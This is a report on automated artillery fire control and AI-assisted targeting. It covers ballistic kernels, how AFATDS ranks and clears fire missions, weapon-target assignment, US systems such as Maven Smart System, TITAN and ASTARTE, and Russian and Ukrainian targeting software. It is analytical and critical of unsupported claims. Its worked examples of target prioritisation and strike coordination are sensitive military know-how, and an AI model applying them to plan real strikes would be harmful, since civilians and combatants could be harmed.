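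Systems that share the kernel can still differ. *NATO armaments ballistic kernel*, a Norwegian report on building it into the later Odin2 system, documents the changes that engineers made to the standard release and their tests of its accuracy and functions. Two armies with the same kernel will also get different answers if one has an older weather report. A fault in the common code could reach many armies at once, so each has good reason to test its own version.

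### Automation on the gun

Correct settings are useful only if the crew knows where the gun is and which way its barrel points. Crews traditionally determined both with a survey, a sight and aiming posts set in the ground, which took time at every new position. An inertial navigation unit replaces much of that work. Its gyroscopes and accelerometers measure each turn and change of speed, and the unit adds these up from a known starting point to track the gun without an outside signal. The gyroscopes can also find north from the earth's rotation.

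Small errors also add up, so manufacturers combine the unit with other sensors. *Indirect Fire Systems*, a page by the manufacturer Kearfott, describes a sensor that measures how far the vehicle has driven. Firing also shocks the unit, and an industry briefing to NDIA puts this shock at more than 400 times the force of gravity when the unit is mounted directly on the gun. The unit's shock-absorbing mounts must return to exactly the same position after each shot, because an error of 1/6400 of a circle moves a shell sideways by about 20 metres at a range of 20 kilometres.

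The M109A6 Paladin, a US self-propelled howitzer, combines most of these functions. The U.S. Army's *Digital Fire Control* (2014) explains that the howitzer receives missions over a digital link, finds its own position and computes its aim with an onboard ballistic kernel. Motors then move the barrel to the calculated direction and elevation, a step called automatic laying.

Digital fire orders differ in how much calculation they leave to the howitzer. According to the US Army's professional journal Field Artillery (2002), AFATDS could send a Paladin the finished settings, or it could send the target and method of attack and leave the ballistic calculation to the howitzer. Towed guns received finished settings on a display. The Army has since digitised its towed howitzers, but the crew of an M777 still turns handwheels to aim the gun. Digital orders keep the crew from mishearing a number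 over the radio.

Automatic loading requires separate machinery and is less common. Soldiers still handle a Paladin's shells and charges. Sweden's Archer, a truck-mounted howitzer, loads from a magazine while the crew stays in the armoured cab. This shortens the laying interval and protects the crew until the magazine needs refilling.

Two products introduced in 2026 are meant to bring more of this automation to existing guns. BAE Systems, the British arms manufacturer, presented its Next Generation Indirect Fire Control System in June. *BAE Systems launches indirect fire control system based on Ukraine lessons* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports the company's view that drones with AI could measure how far a shell landed from the target and send the correction back to the guns. The data could come directly from a drone, a satellite or a ground robot, if the army's procedures allow it.

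In a statement published in EDR Magazine as *BAE Systems launches new digital fires capability at EUROSATORY*, BAE promises faster targeting and better accuracy but gives no test results. Despite the announced launch, an official quoted in Shephard Media's *BAE Systems' new digital fires system to be ready for demonstration* (2026) said that the company was still developing and testing the software and hoped to show it to customers at the end of the year. The most practical part of the plan is to fit the system to guns that armies already own, such as the M777 and the British light gun, and to keep the aiming computer on the gun. In principle, a gun with its own computer can still calculate its settings when the network fails, if the crew can still get the target's coordinates.

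Ukraine's KRIP-A, made by the company Antabos, is further along, and its developers demonstrated it in April 2026. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Automated Artillery Fire Control System Based on KRIP-A System* describes a system that uses inertial navigation, calculates the settings automatically and lays the gun automatically under control from the gun commander's terminal. The developers compare its level of automation to that of the French Caesar howitzer. They had already tested it on the Bohdana, a Ukrainian truck-mounted 155 mm gun, and an officer of Ukraine's artillery command had announced such tests in late 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* reports that some guns, including the Bohdana, already use the system.

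The claimed savings are less certain. Militarnyi reports that KRIP-A needs a fifth of the usual adjusting rounds and cuts the ammunition spent on hitting targets to 30 per cent. Ukrainska Pravda reports that the overall cost of hitting targets falls by about 30 per cent. If a target used to take 100 shells, the first report implies a saving of 70 shells, and the second implies a saving equal to the price of about 30. Both figures come from the developer, and one outlet may have confused "to" with "by". The smaller saving is the safer reading, but neither article describes a trial that would support it.

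### How AFATDS applies a commander's guidance

Besides computing gun settings, fire-direction software can work out the tactical questions of whether to fire, with what and how much. NATO planned a companion to NABK for this purpose, the "appreciation kernel", whose task Sowa's slides summarize as "Who fires what? How? How many? Where?" In the US Army, AFATDS does this by applying settings that the commander's staff enters beforehand. Colonel James Boatner, then the Army's system manager for artillery software, explained these staff settings in Field Artillery. He described the software of 2002, and later versions will differ in detail.

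AFATDS ranks requests for fire by giving each a mission value between 0 and 100. This value is usually a weighted average of up to four scores: the type of target, whether the target is on a list of planned on-call targets, the priority of the unit asking for fire, and whether the target lies in an area the commander has marked as important. In Boatner's sample settings, the weights are 70 per cent for the type of target, 20 per cent for the unit's priority, 10 per cent for the area and zero for the on-call list.

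Changing the weights can reverse the order of two targets, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose the weights are 70 for type, 20 for the priority of the unit that reported the target and 10 for area. A rocket launcher that scores 90, 50 and 0 has a value of 63 + 10 + 0 = 73. A supply truck scores 40 for type, 100 because the leading unit reported it and 100 because it is in a marked area, so its value is 28 + 20 + 10 = 58, and it ranks below the launcher. If the commander changes the weights to 30, 60 and 10, the launcher drops to 57 and the truck rises to 82.

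Other settings determine how to attack:

- Cut-off values reserve scarce weapons. In the sample, a mission needs a value of 10 for mortars, 20 for cannon, 30 for rockets and missiles and 35 for aircraft or naval guns.
- A target table marks the most important types for immediate attack or attack as the staff acquires them, gives the effect wanted on each and lists types to exclude.
- Attack methods fix the shell, fuze and number of volleys for a type of target. Where the commander gives only a desired effect, AFATDS calculates the ammunition from tables of weapon effects.
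- Restrictions bar a unit from firing certain combinations of shell and fuze, and cap the number of volleys and firing units.

The cap on volleys also affects how many platoons fire and how long they take. Suppose a target needs 36 volleys and the limit is six per platoon. AFATDS must use six platoons, and the shells arrive in a short, heavy burst. If the limit is 18, two platoons are enough, but they take three times as long and the enemy has time to take cover. Boatner therefore advises commanders who want massed fire to set a low cap on volleys and a high cap on units.

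AFATDS also checks each target against the boundaries and protected areas on its map. The staff sets a buffer around the aiming point to allow for the spread of the effects. If the buffer touches a restricted area, or the target lies in another unit's zone, the software stops the mission and sends a request for clearance. The recommended buffer was 300 metres for cannon and rockets. In a 2001 exercise set in populated terrain, the 4th Infantry Division used 600 metres for cannon and 2,000 metres for rocket launchers. The larger buffers produced many more clearance requests, but Boatner reports that they kept civilian casualties low and that brigade commanders still found the fires responsive. The casualties were simulated, so the exercise tested the procedure but did not measure the real danger to civilians.

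In that version, only zones and control measures triggered a clearance request, not the symbols of friendly units on the map. A platoon that had strayed outside its zone would therefore not have stopped a mission. The Army planned to add a check on friendly positions once its tracking data improved.

Colonel Charles Allen, who commanded the division's artillery, describes in the same issue how his staff drew more than 400 no-fire and restricted areas around towns and protected sites. Missions inside these areas went to a commander, who consulted a military lawyer and a civil affairs officer before deciding. Several times they found that the civilians had left, or that only enemy troops remained. Allen concluded that the staff should have updated the areas regularly. The older manual contains the same warning about TACFIRE. Here the outdated settings were too cautious and delayed missions,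 but an outdated list of priority targets could send shells to the wrong place.

The staff also decides in advance which missions a person will review by setting "intervention points", which stop a mission until an operator accepts, changes or rejects the recommended attack. If the staff leaves the setting at "All", every mission stops at every headquarters, which Boatner considers too slow. He recommends "management by exception". One of his example rules saves time by stopping only missions of ordinary urgency with a value below 50, but this means that operators review the least important targets, while those that AFATDS rates as urgent or valuable pass through automatically.

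In Boatner's model brigade, a request for cannon fire passes automatically through the battalion's and the brigade's fire support cells unless it needs clearance or AFATDS recommends refusing it. An operator at the artillery battalion then approves it before the order goes to the guns, so the request is reviewed once instead of repeatedly.

It also allowed ambitious speed goals. Lieutenant General Benjamin Griffin, the division's former commander, gave its standard as 59 seconds or less from acquiring a target to firing, with more time allowed close to friendly troops. That was a goal, not a measured average, but it is further reason to doubt that the 20 minutes officials later used as the baseline for Project Convergence was normal for a well-drilled unit.

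Stored guidance works only if every computer in the chain has the same settings and a complete list of units. The Joint Multinational Readiness Center, the US Army's training centre at Hohenfels in Germany, finds that units often leave companies or supporting units out of the database, and that missions then fail to reach every headquarters. The US Army's *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread* reports that AXS, the replacement for AFATDS, sent a mission to a rocket launcher in a dry run in May 2025. Someone still has to enter what the commander wants, so the new software will not remove this setup work.

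### Matching several guns to several targets

Ranking requests one by one can waste guns when several targets appear at the same time. In an invented example, two batteries are free and each can take one target. The times run from the order to the end of the mission.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Battery A | 40 s | 50 s |
| Battery B | 60 s | 120 s |

A simple rule assigns each target in turn to the fastest free battery. Target 1 goes to battery A (40 seconds), which leaves target 2 to battery B (120 seconds), for a total of 160 seconds. Assigning target 1 to battery B (60 seconds) and target 2 to battery A (50 seconds) reduces the total to 110 seconds. Battery A is faster against both targets, but it saves 70 seconds on target 2 and only 20 on target 1, so it is better used against target 2.

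With two batteries, a person can see this at a glance. Ten batteries can be assigned to ten targets in more than 3.6 million ways. Software can still find the lowest total time quickly, because each pairing of a battery with a target adds a fixed number of seconds whatever the other batteries do.

Military planners usually face a harder version, the weapon-target assignment problem. Each target has a value, each weapon has a probability of destroying each target, and several weapons may fire at the same one. The aim is to minimise the value likely to survive. For a single target this is:

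surviving value = target value × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second weapons destroy the target. Suppose the target is worth 10 points and each gun has a 50 per cent chance of destroying it. The first gun reduces the expected surviving value to 5, the second to 2.5 and the third to 1.25. The third gun removes only 1.25 points, so it may be more useful against another target. Because each gun's contribution depends on where the others are firing, software cannot score each pairing of gun and target separately and add up the scores.

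Weapon-target assignment is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that solving the basic formulation for 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes. Newer methods reformulate the problem and can handle more than 10,000 of each. Those results assume that all targets are known at the start. For targets that appear at random, the paper proposes planning a limited time ahead and solving the problem again as new ones arrive.

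The paper deals with air defence, where many missiles or drones may arrive at once. Boatner's cannon battalion has only six firing platoons, a much smaller problem, so computing power is unlikely to be what limits artillery. Simple rules also often do well. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes an older method that repeatedly picks the assignment with the largest immediate gain and comes close to the best result.

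They focus on communication. A central computer needs reports from every unit, and if it fails, the whole plan fails. Radio messages can also give away a unit's position. In their method, each unit calculates how much its own weapon would reduce the surviving value and sends this to its neighbours as a bid. The units then settle conflicting bids among themselves. The method did better than two comparable methods, with less communication, but only in simulations.

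An assignment is optimal only for the quantity someone chose to minimise, and a commander might reasonably choose any of three plans in the invented case. The 110-second plan finishes target 1 after 60 seconds. The simple rule is worse on the chosen measure but finishes target 1 after 40 seconds, which may save lives if that target is a mortar firing on friendly infantry. Having battery A engage both targets in succession would take only 90 seconds of total firing time, but target 2 would have to wait until target 1 was finished.

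The times may also be wrong. If battery B's shells must cross a helicopter route to reach target 1, and clearance adds more than 50 seconds to that mission alone, the 110-second plan takes longer than the 160-second one. The probabilities of destruction may be wrong too, since they depend on how well the target is protected and how accurately someone has located it. Neither the example nor the basic formula includes the shells a battery will need tomorrow or the danger that firing now will expose it to counterfire. Mammadov and colleagues add a penalty for each weapon used, but a person still has to decide how many points of target value a shell is worth.

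The formula does not account for civilians near the target either. Staff can rule out an attack or add a penalty for expected harm, but only if they know civilians are there. The calculation also assumes the target was identified correctly, whether by an observer or by machine-learned recognition software. If a reported howitzer is actually a decoy or a farm vehicle, the fire-direction software will still assign the best available battery to it.

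## Machine learning for finding targets and clearing airspace

Fire-direction software works from targets that an observer, a radar or an intelligence staff has already found. Finding and checking those targets usually takes longer than calculating the gun settings, and the US military now uses machine learning for part of that work.

The tactical settings in AFATDS are rules that people wrote, but nobody can write a comparable rule for recognising a howitzer in a photograph, because its appearance changes with the viewing angle and the camouflage net. Engineers instead train a program on many labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The trained program returns a label and a score. The label is sometimes wrong, and errors can become more frequent when new images differ from the training images.

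Validation and clearance are slow because they depend on information that other people hold. According to the Lieber Institute article, sensors deliver data in different formats and with varying confidence, and airspace data may be spread across several systems or updated by hand. In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, says staffs used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Those figures are surely rhetorical, but the complaint is common.

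Three US systems aim to reduce these delays. All are decision-support systems, which rank or recommend targets or actions but formally leave the decision to a person.

| System | Input | Output | Handover to a person | Main delay it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System (MSS) | Satellite and drone images, radar, signals intelligence, documents | Prioritised queue of targets, ranked list of weapons | Operator validates the target, picks a weapon and orders the strike | Searching images, validation, moving data between systems |
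| TITAN | Data from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors | Target nominations for long-range weapons | Analyst approves or denies each nomination, then a commander decides | Validation |
| ASTARTE | Airspace data from existing command systems, requests for flight paths | Live airspace picture, routes without conflicts, options for a strike | Airspace staff choose among the options | Airspace clearance |

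### Detecting objects in images

Project Maven began in 2017, when US drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Commercial satellites also collect too many images to review by hand; the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Maven's computer-vision models mark possible targets in video feeds with yellow boxes, and an analyst then accepts or corrects each label.

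The analyst's workload depends heavily on how rare the targets are. Suppose a batch of images contains 10,000 vehicle-sized objects, of which 20 are howitzers. A model that flags 90 per cent of the howitzers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else will produce 18 correct detections and about 100 false ones. The analyst then has about 118 objects to check instead of 10,000, but about 85 per cent of the flags are wrong.

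Engineers can raise the score an object needs before the model flags it. If that reduces the share of howitzers found to 70 per cent and the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, the model shows the analyst 14 howitzers and 10 false alarms, and misses six howitzers. A commander should decide on the setting, because it depends on whether missing a gun is worse than wasting time on a false alarm.

Performance also changes with the scene. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm in war, reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert where weather suddenly changes the landscape. The figure is hard to apply because "accuracy" could refer to missed vehicles, false alarms or wrong labels, but the weakness itself is well documented. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's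 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop, a safeguard that depends on someone noticing the drop.

### Combining reports from several sensors

Fusion combines reports from different sensors into one picture. The software first compares the positions, times and descriptions in two reports to decide whether they describe the same object. If they do, it can merge them into a better estimate of what the object is and where it is.

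The gain in location can be small. Take the US planning errors of 75 metres for a radar and 150 metres for sound ranging. If the two errors are independent and behave like standard deviations, the best combination gives the radar four times the weight of the sound report, and its error follows from:

1 ÷ combined error² = 1 ÷ 75² + 1 ÷ 150²

The combined error is 67 metres, only eight better than the radar alone.

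Identification can improve much more. In the image example, suppose a second sensor that picks up radio signals confirms 80 per cent of the 18 real howitzers and 2 per cent of the 100 false detections. About 14 howitzers and two false detections remain, so the share of correct flags rises from 15 per cent to almost 90, but about four real howitzers are missed because the second sensor did not confirm them. The calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are unrelated, and a decoy fitted with a radio transmitter would fool both. The formulas are old statistics that do not need machine learning, which mainly supplies the detections that go into them.

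The Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) is the US Army's vehicle-mounted ground station for targeting. Graham (2023) explains in *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires* that the Army wants TITAN particularly for long-range weapons, because high-altitude and space sensors can find targets far behind the front. A related programme, Project Linchpin, was set up to train models that detect objects and alert analysts.

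Lawrence (2026), in *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*, describes how TITAN filters sensor data and recommends the more likely targets to an analyst. The analyst approves or denies each one, and approved targets go to the fires staff, where a commander decides whether to strike. Major Dell Barnes, a product manager, called this having "a human on the loop". The phrase normally describes a system that runs by itself within limits while a person can intervene. Barnes also said that the analyst will always be the approving authority, which is stricter. How often analysts would reject a recommendation under time pressure depends on the analysts as much as on the software.

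The Army had received ten TITAN prototypes by September 2026, when it ordered eight more. It had tried the system that summer at Project Convergence in the Mojave Desert, where officials said TITAN had combined images with signals intelligence and passed targets to units that could strike them. Colonel Jonathan Lipscomb, the project manager, says that automated target nominations drastically reduce sensor-to-shooter time, but he gave no figure. When asked what needed work, he mentioned tactics and getting the force to accept the new process.

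### A radar fix against a fused picture

In counterfire, fusing data from several sensors adds context but takes time. A fix from the Q-53 radar arrives almost at once but without context, so it may point to a restricted area. According to the Lieber Institute article, TITAN could add data from other sensors about the location, a confidence level and the details a fires cell needs, and combine them into a recommendation. When the article appeared in April 2026, counterfire cells still relied mainly on the radar data.

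Combining information from several sources adds little delay when the extra information is already in a database. Software can quickly check whether a school or a known artillery position is listed at the target's coordinates. But if the staff has to send a drone to look, the howitzer will probably be gone. Even a ten-second wait for a second sensor would lose the target in the hypothetical counterfire case, where faster clearance let the mission succeed with five seconds to spare.

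Fusion therefore suits proactive counterfire better, since the staff has hours to gather evidence before the enemy fires. For reactive counterfire, the most useful contribution is probably mapping protected sites and likely firing positions in advance, which gives each new radar fix some context if the staff keeps the maps current.

### Ranking targets in Maven Smart System

Staff use MSS, built by the US company Palantir, to see and act on the output of Maven's models, among other things. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. MSS scores the incoming data, queues possible targets by priority and fills in much of the paperwork for each. When an operator selects a target, MSS lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, ranked by time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator picks one,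 orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Much of the saving comes from joining separate systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand among "eight or nine systems". In September, Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the number replaced was "six, eight, ten". Joining those systems is ordinary software engineering, and it removes the waits between steps whether or not any model is involved.

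The ranking combines learned and rule-based scoring, according to the Lieber Institute. An officer who disagrees with a ranking in AFATDS can find and change the weight that put, for example, a supply truck above a rocket launcher. A learned score does not come with a similar list of reasons, although the operator can still look at the image. MSS can also pass target nominations straight to a fire-control system, but software such as AFATDS or AXS must still calculate the settings for a howitzer.

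MSS had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the US war with Iran began, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October.

Officials cite the war as proof of speed. According to Harper, Stanley told the conference that MSS had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. CSIS puts the total for the first 24 hours at more than 1,000, which it calls ten times what was possible before MSS. These figures count strikes but do not measure how long each one took. Staffs normally prepare the first day's targets long beforehand, so that day's total is weak evidence of how fast anyone can handle a howitzer that appears without warning.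 The totals also cover the whole air and missile campaign, and they do not show how many targets were correctly identified. Critics told a Washington hearing in September that AI targeting may outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Predicting conflicts with aircraft

Even after a target is validated, artillery can't fire until the airspace is clear. Paul Zablocky, who managed ASTARTE for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, told Airforce Technology that coordination between artillery and aircraft was "slow and inexact" because people did it by talking to each other. Staffs set up fairly fixed corridors and zones to keep the two apart. A fixed zone is safe and simple, but it closes airspace to aircraft for much longer than a shell needs to pass through it.

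Software can compare paths in time as well as space. Ignoring air resistance, a shell's greatest height depends only on its time of flight:

greatest height = 9.8 × (time of flight in seconds)² ÷ 8

A shell that flies for 60 seconds climbs to roughly 4,400 metres and is below 600 metres for only about the first two seconds and the last two. A helicopter at 600 metres halfway along the route is in little danger from it, even though their paths cross on a flat map. A jet at 4,400 metres could be in danger only if it reaches the crossing point at about the same time as the shell. The software has to predict where each aircraft will be, add a safety margin and look for overlaps with the shell's path.

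ASTARTE (Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution) does this for the air over a US Army division. DARPA was focusing on an area 100 kilometres square, from the ground to 18,000 feet (about 5,500 metres). RUSI gives a flight time of 75 seconds for a shell travelling 25 kilometres. By the same formula, that shell would climb to about 6,900 metres, so someone would still have to clear the air above the space ASTARTE covers.

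DARPA (2023) describes a demonstration in late 2022 at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. An Army planning program sent ASTARTE requests for flight paths, each specifying a start and end point, a time and a range of altitudes. ASTARTE returned complete routes that avoided friendly artillery, missiles and other aircraft as well as enemy fire. Zablocky said it could create complex alternatives "in seconds". The battle was simulated, and that time refers to planning a route. DARPA does not report how long a person took to approve one.

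Later trials were more realistic. At Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, soldiers and airmen staffed a mock division airspace cell and used ASTARTE with simulated data and live data from an Air Force exercise. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE* reports that the participants relied much less on their older systems than in previous tests and understood better how the software reached its suggestions, but it gives no task times. In 2025 the Army and Air Force used ASTARTE at Project Convergence in a partly live, partly simulated exercise with artillery, jets and attack helicopters, according to Shephard Media's *US services test Raytheon ASTARTE AI-enabled software system*. RTX (2025), the maker, says the software reduces planning time by predicting how others will use the airspace.

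Machine learning seems most useful in ASTARTE for that prediction. Routing an aircraft around a closed block of air is a search problem that conventional programs can handle, and DARPA's account does not identify which parts of the system use machine learning. ASTARTE aims to shorten a larger delay than any ballistic program could, but clearance depends on aircraft reporting their positions, so a small drone that reports nothing will be missing from the system's picture of the airspace.

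### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted evidence for MSS is a comparison of staff numbers. The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, helped develop the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Its targeting cell of about 20 people is said to have matched one of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Lieber Institute article repeats the comparison, and CSIS calls it the most striking public measure of what MSS adds to productivity. Both take it from the same passage in Probasco, so neither independently confirms it.

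Probasco writes that the corps "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which handled urgent targets and is considered by many the most efficient in US military history. The brief does not define performance. It gives no number of targets per hour, time per target or error rate for either cell, and no source for the two staff figures. It covers how the military and its contractors built MSS and deliberately omits the system's details. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. The corps was a formal partner in the project and shared MSS data with the researchers, so the people being assessed supplied much of the evidence.

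The headcounts may not cover the same work. More than 2,000 people is a lot for a cell that dealt only with urgent targets, so the figure may include much of a wartime air headquarters. The 20 may leave out people the cell depended on. Probasco's team saw several company engineers working alongside the soldiers at the exercise, and at least 21 companies contributed to the system. The 2003 cell also faced a real enemy with civilians nearby, while Scarlet Dragon ended with live fire at practice targets. Satellites and networks improved in the twenty years between the two, so MSS cannot explain the whole difference in headcount.

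The claim that far fewer people can now process a similar number of targets is still believable, because software is good at searching images and copying data between systems, two tasks that once took a lot of labour. The comparison does not show that the smaller cell was faster or that its targets were as well chosen.

Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the same corps's work on AI targeting, had earlier given a figure for time saved. He said that AI had cut decision-making in a simulated fight from as long as five hours to one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The five-hour baseline is a worst case, as is common in this field, and even one hour is far too slow for counterfire.

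Army leaders want to go much further, to 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decision needed only one of them, they would have 72 seconds per decision. Any decision that also needs a second person, such as a lawyer or an airspace controller, leaves less time for the others.

### Language models and fire control

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a newer addition. In October 2025, Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* reported that these models could not yet do the spatial reasoning or follow the battlefield in real time well enough to give a soldier a plan to act on. This was the reporter's summary of remarks about both artillery and air defence by Major General Frank Lozano, head of the Army office that buys missiles, at the Army's main annual trade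 meeting. Lozano wanted AI-enabled fire control to handle many threats at once with fewer soldiers, and asked industry to develop the missing capabilities.

Language models had improved a great deal by late 2026, so Lozano's verdict is a poor guide to what they can do now. According to CSIS, the language models in MSS answer analysts' questions in ordinary English, search for patterns across thousands of image detections and suggest courses of action. CSIS also cites reporting that US forces used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, through MSS in the war with Iran. An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither figure can be checked, because no baseline time or definition of targeting is given.

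After a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 and began to move away from Claude. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply models for classified networks, though CSIS could not yet say which of these models, if any, would run in MSS.

These uses are all in intelligence and planning. Language models may never need to calculate a barrel elevation, which conventional software already does reliably, or check whether a shell will cross a helicopter's path, which ASTARTE is meant to do. A language model could pass the coordinates to those programs and explain the results to the operator. Lozano's requirement for a model that keeps up with a moving battle and gives a soldier a sound plan in time to use it was harder to meet. CSIS describes models that suggest plans, but it reports no test of whether the plans are sound or fast enough for artillery.

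## Ukraine's artillery applications and Russia's reconnaissance-fire systems

Soviet officers wanted to link sensors to guns long before cheap drones made it practical. In the 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, and other theorists expected accurate long-range weapons to break up the continuous front line. Units would have to spread out to survive, and small, scattered groups of guns would have to combine their fire. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, trace current Russian methods back to these ideas. One of the theorists, Vladimir Slipchenko, predicted a fragmented battlefield much like the one in Ukraine, though he was thinking of missiles and did not foresee the mass use of drones.

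### The reconnaissance-fire complex

A reconnaissance-fire complex joins reconnaissance, a fire direction centre and tactical artillery under one commander, who can destroy an important target almost as soon as someone finds it. Grau and Bartles (2018), in *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age*, distinguish it from the reconnaissance-strike complex, which does the same at greater depth with missiles and aircraft. The commander assembles the reconnaissance-fire complex from existing units for a particular task. The complex saves time because no other headquarters has to pass on the target or lend the guns.

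Russian artillery is organized in a way that suits this idea. A battery or battalion commander normally calls for fire from beside the infantry or tank commander he supports, or from a position where he can watch the battlefield himself. Another officer stays with the guns and works out their settings.

In 2018 people still relayed target coordinates from drone to gun. The drone's operators worked out the coordinates and gave them to an observer in an armoured reconnaissance vehicle, who passed them to the fire direction team. Strelets, a small tablet computer worn on a soldier's vest, can remove some of these steps. The soldier marks the target on a digital map, and the coordinates go to command posts, gunners and pilots. According to Russian reports, Strelets halved the time needed to bring down fire. Its own radio reaches only 1.5 kilometres, so longer links depend on relays or other networks.

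Russian officials claimed far more. Major General Vadim Marusin said that the cycle from reconnaissance to engagement took "literally 10 seconds", which is enough time for little more than data transfer. Reports from an exercise in the Urals gave three to four minutes from detection to engagement, which is believable for a rehearsed mission.

### Russian response times in combat

The fighting in the Donbas in 2014 and 2015 suited Russia's reconnaissance-fire complex because it covered a small area that Russia could fill with drones and other sensors. Lisiecki, Korowaj and Jędryczka point out in *Fighting the Enemy's Artillery in the War in Ukraine* (2024) that Russian guns also fired from across the border, where Ukraine could not shoot back.

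On the much longer front of 2022, results varied widely. Drone-directed Russian shells hit one Ukrainian battery while it was still setting up. Other Ukrainian soldiers remembered a lag of nearly three hours between detection and fire. According to one account, Russian forces fired three ballistic missiles at a single reconnaissance platoon, which suggests that they had no more suitable precision weapon available. According to 19FortyFive, RUSI analysts Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds put the usual delay for Russian counterfire at half an hour but found that linking a drone spotter to the guns cut it to a few minutes.

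| Period | Reported Russian time from detection to fire | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Donbas, 2014–15 | "Within minutes" | Kaushal and Cranny-Evans |
| Start of the 2022 invasion | 10–15 minutes on average | Lisiecki and colleagues |
| Spring 2022 | Close to 3 hours in the slowest cases | Ukrainian soldiers, in Kaushal and Cranny-Evans |
| Full-scale war, no date given | 30 minutes; 3–5 with a linked drone | Watling and Reynolds, in 19FortyFive |
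| After the front stabilised in 2023 | Up to 30 minutes | Lisiecki and colleagues |

Rather than improving steadily, Russian artillery seems to have responded quickly when a drone was watching the target and its crew could contact the guns, and more slowly otherwise. Cranny-Evans's figures for RUSI, three and 30 minutes, fit this pattern. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these analysts work with the same institute, and the Polish figures come from a social media article by Korowaj, who co-wrote the study. He blames the later delays on guns that moved constantly without automated command systems to track them.

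Russian units linked reconnaissance more closely to fire in 2023. In *Meatgrinder*, their study of the war's second year, Watling and Reynolds describe several drones directly supporting commanders with authority to fire, and identify Strelets as the key system behind this. Some officers used cruder methods. According to Russian military journals cited by RUSI, one bypassed the artillery commander and sent his requests directly to the batteries, while infantry commanders formed their own mortar teams, which needed no further clearance. Around Bakhmut, Russian commanders reportedly planned attacks with AlpineQuest, a commercial navigation app.

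In December 2024, the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command still listed the integration of sensors and weapons among the "missing links" in Russia's system (TRADOC, 2024). It also reported that Russian forces did too little human analysis, which left them open to deception. A faster link between sensors and weapons does not solve this problem, because it also brings fire onto decoys sooner.

### Software from officers and volunteers

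In 2013 Yaroslav Sherstyuk, the self-taught programmer behind the D-30 app, wrote the ballistic calculator that began Ukraine's artillery software. New America calls this program ArtOS. It calculated gun settings from range and weather, and a smartphone version spread quickly among crews. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Sherstyuk withdrew it from the Android app store and the military distributed it instead. GIS Arta grew out of this program and added a network for receiving targets.

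Kropyva ("nettle") came from Army SOS, a volunteer group that first delivered food to soldiers and civilians in the Donbas and turned to technology in 2015. Wealthy Ukrainian donors paid for its development. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Secret Weapon, 'Kropyva' Software*, an article from a state fundraising platform, reports nearly 200,000 installations and a cost of $150 to equip a tablet. Kropyva began as a ballistic calculator. It now stores offline maps, and soldiers also use it to mark minefields and share enemy positions.

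A third program, Armor, focuses more on gunnery. It calculates settings for more than 60 types of weapon, including tanks and infantry vehicles firing at targets their crews cannot see.

### One mission

When a Ukrainian drone operator marks a target on a tablet, such as a Russian mortar in a tree line, Kropyva sends its position to nearby guns, as the military historian Fontanellaz describes in *Kropyva, Ukrainian Artillery App*. In GIS Arta, crews mark themselves as available in advance, much as Uber drivers do. The program highlights the units within range and takes the type of target into account. For example, it might offer a mortar team a target of soldiers in the open and a howitzer crew a vehicle.

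One gun is assigned the mission, and the software calculates settings for that gun's position. According to Markov, the battery's command post can send the data, another gun can relay them, or the crew can retrieve them from a list it received earlier. Using the list avoids a radio transmission that might reveal the gun's position. The crew then leaves its hiding place, fires and drives off.

The drone stays to watch, and its operator reports any miss so the software can correct the settings. Several guns in different places can also fire at the mortar. For their shells to land at the same time, a gun whose shell flies for 50 seconds must fire 15 seconds before one whose shell flies for 35.

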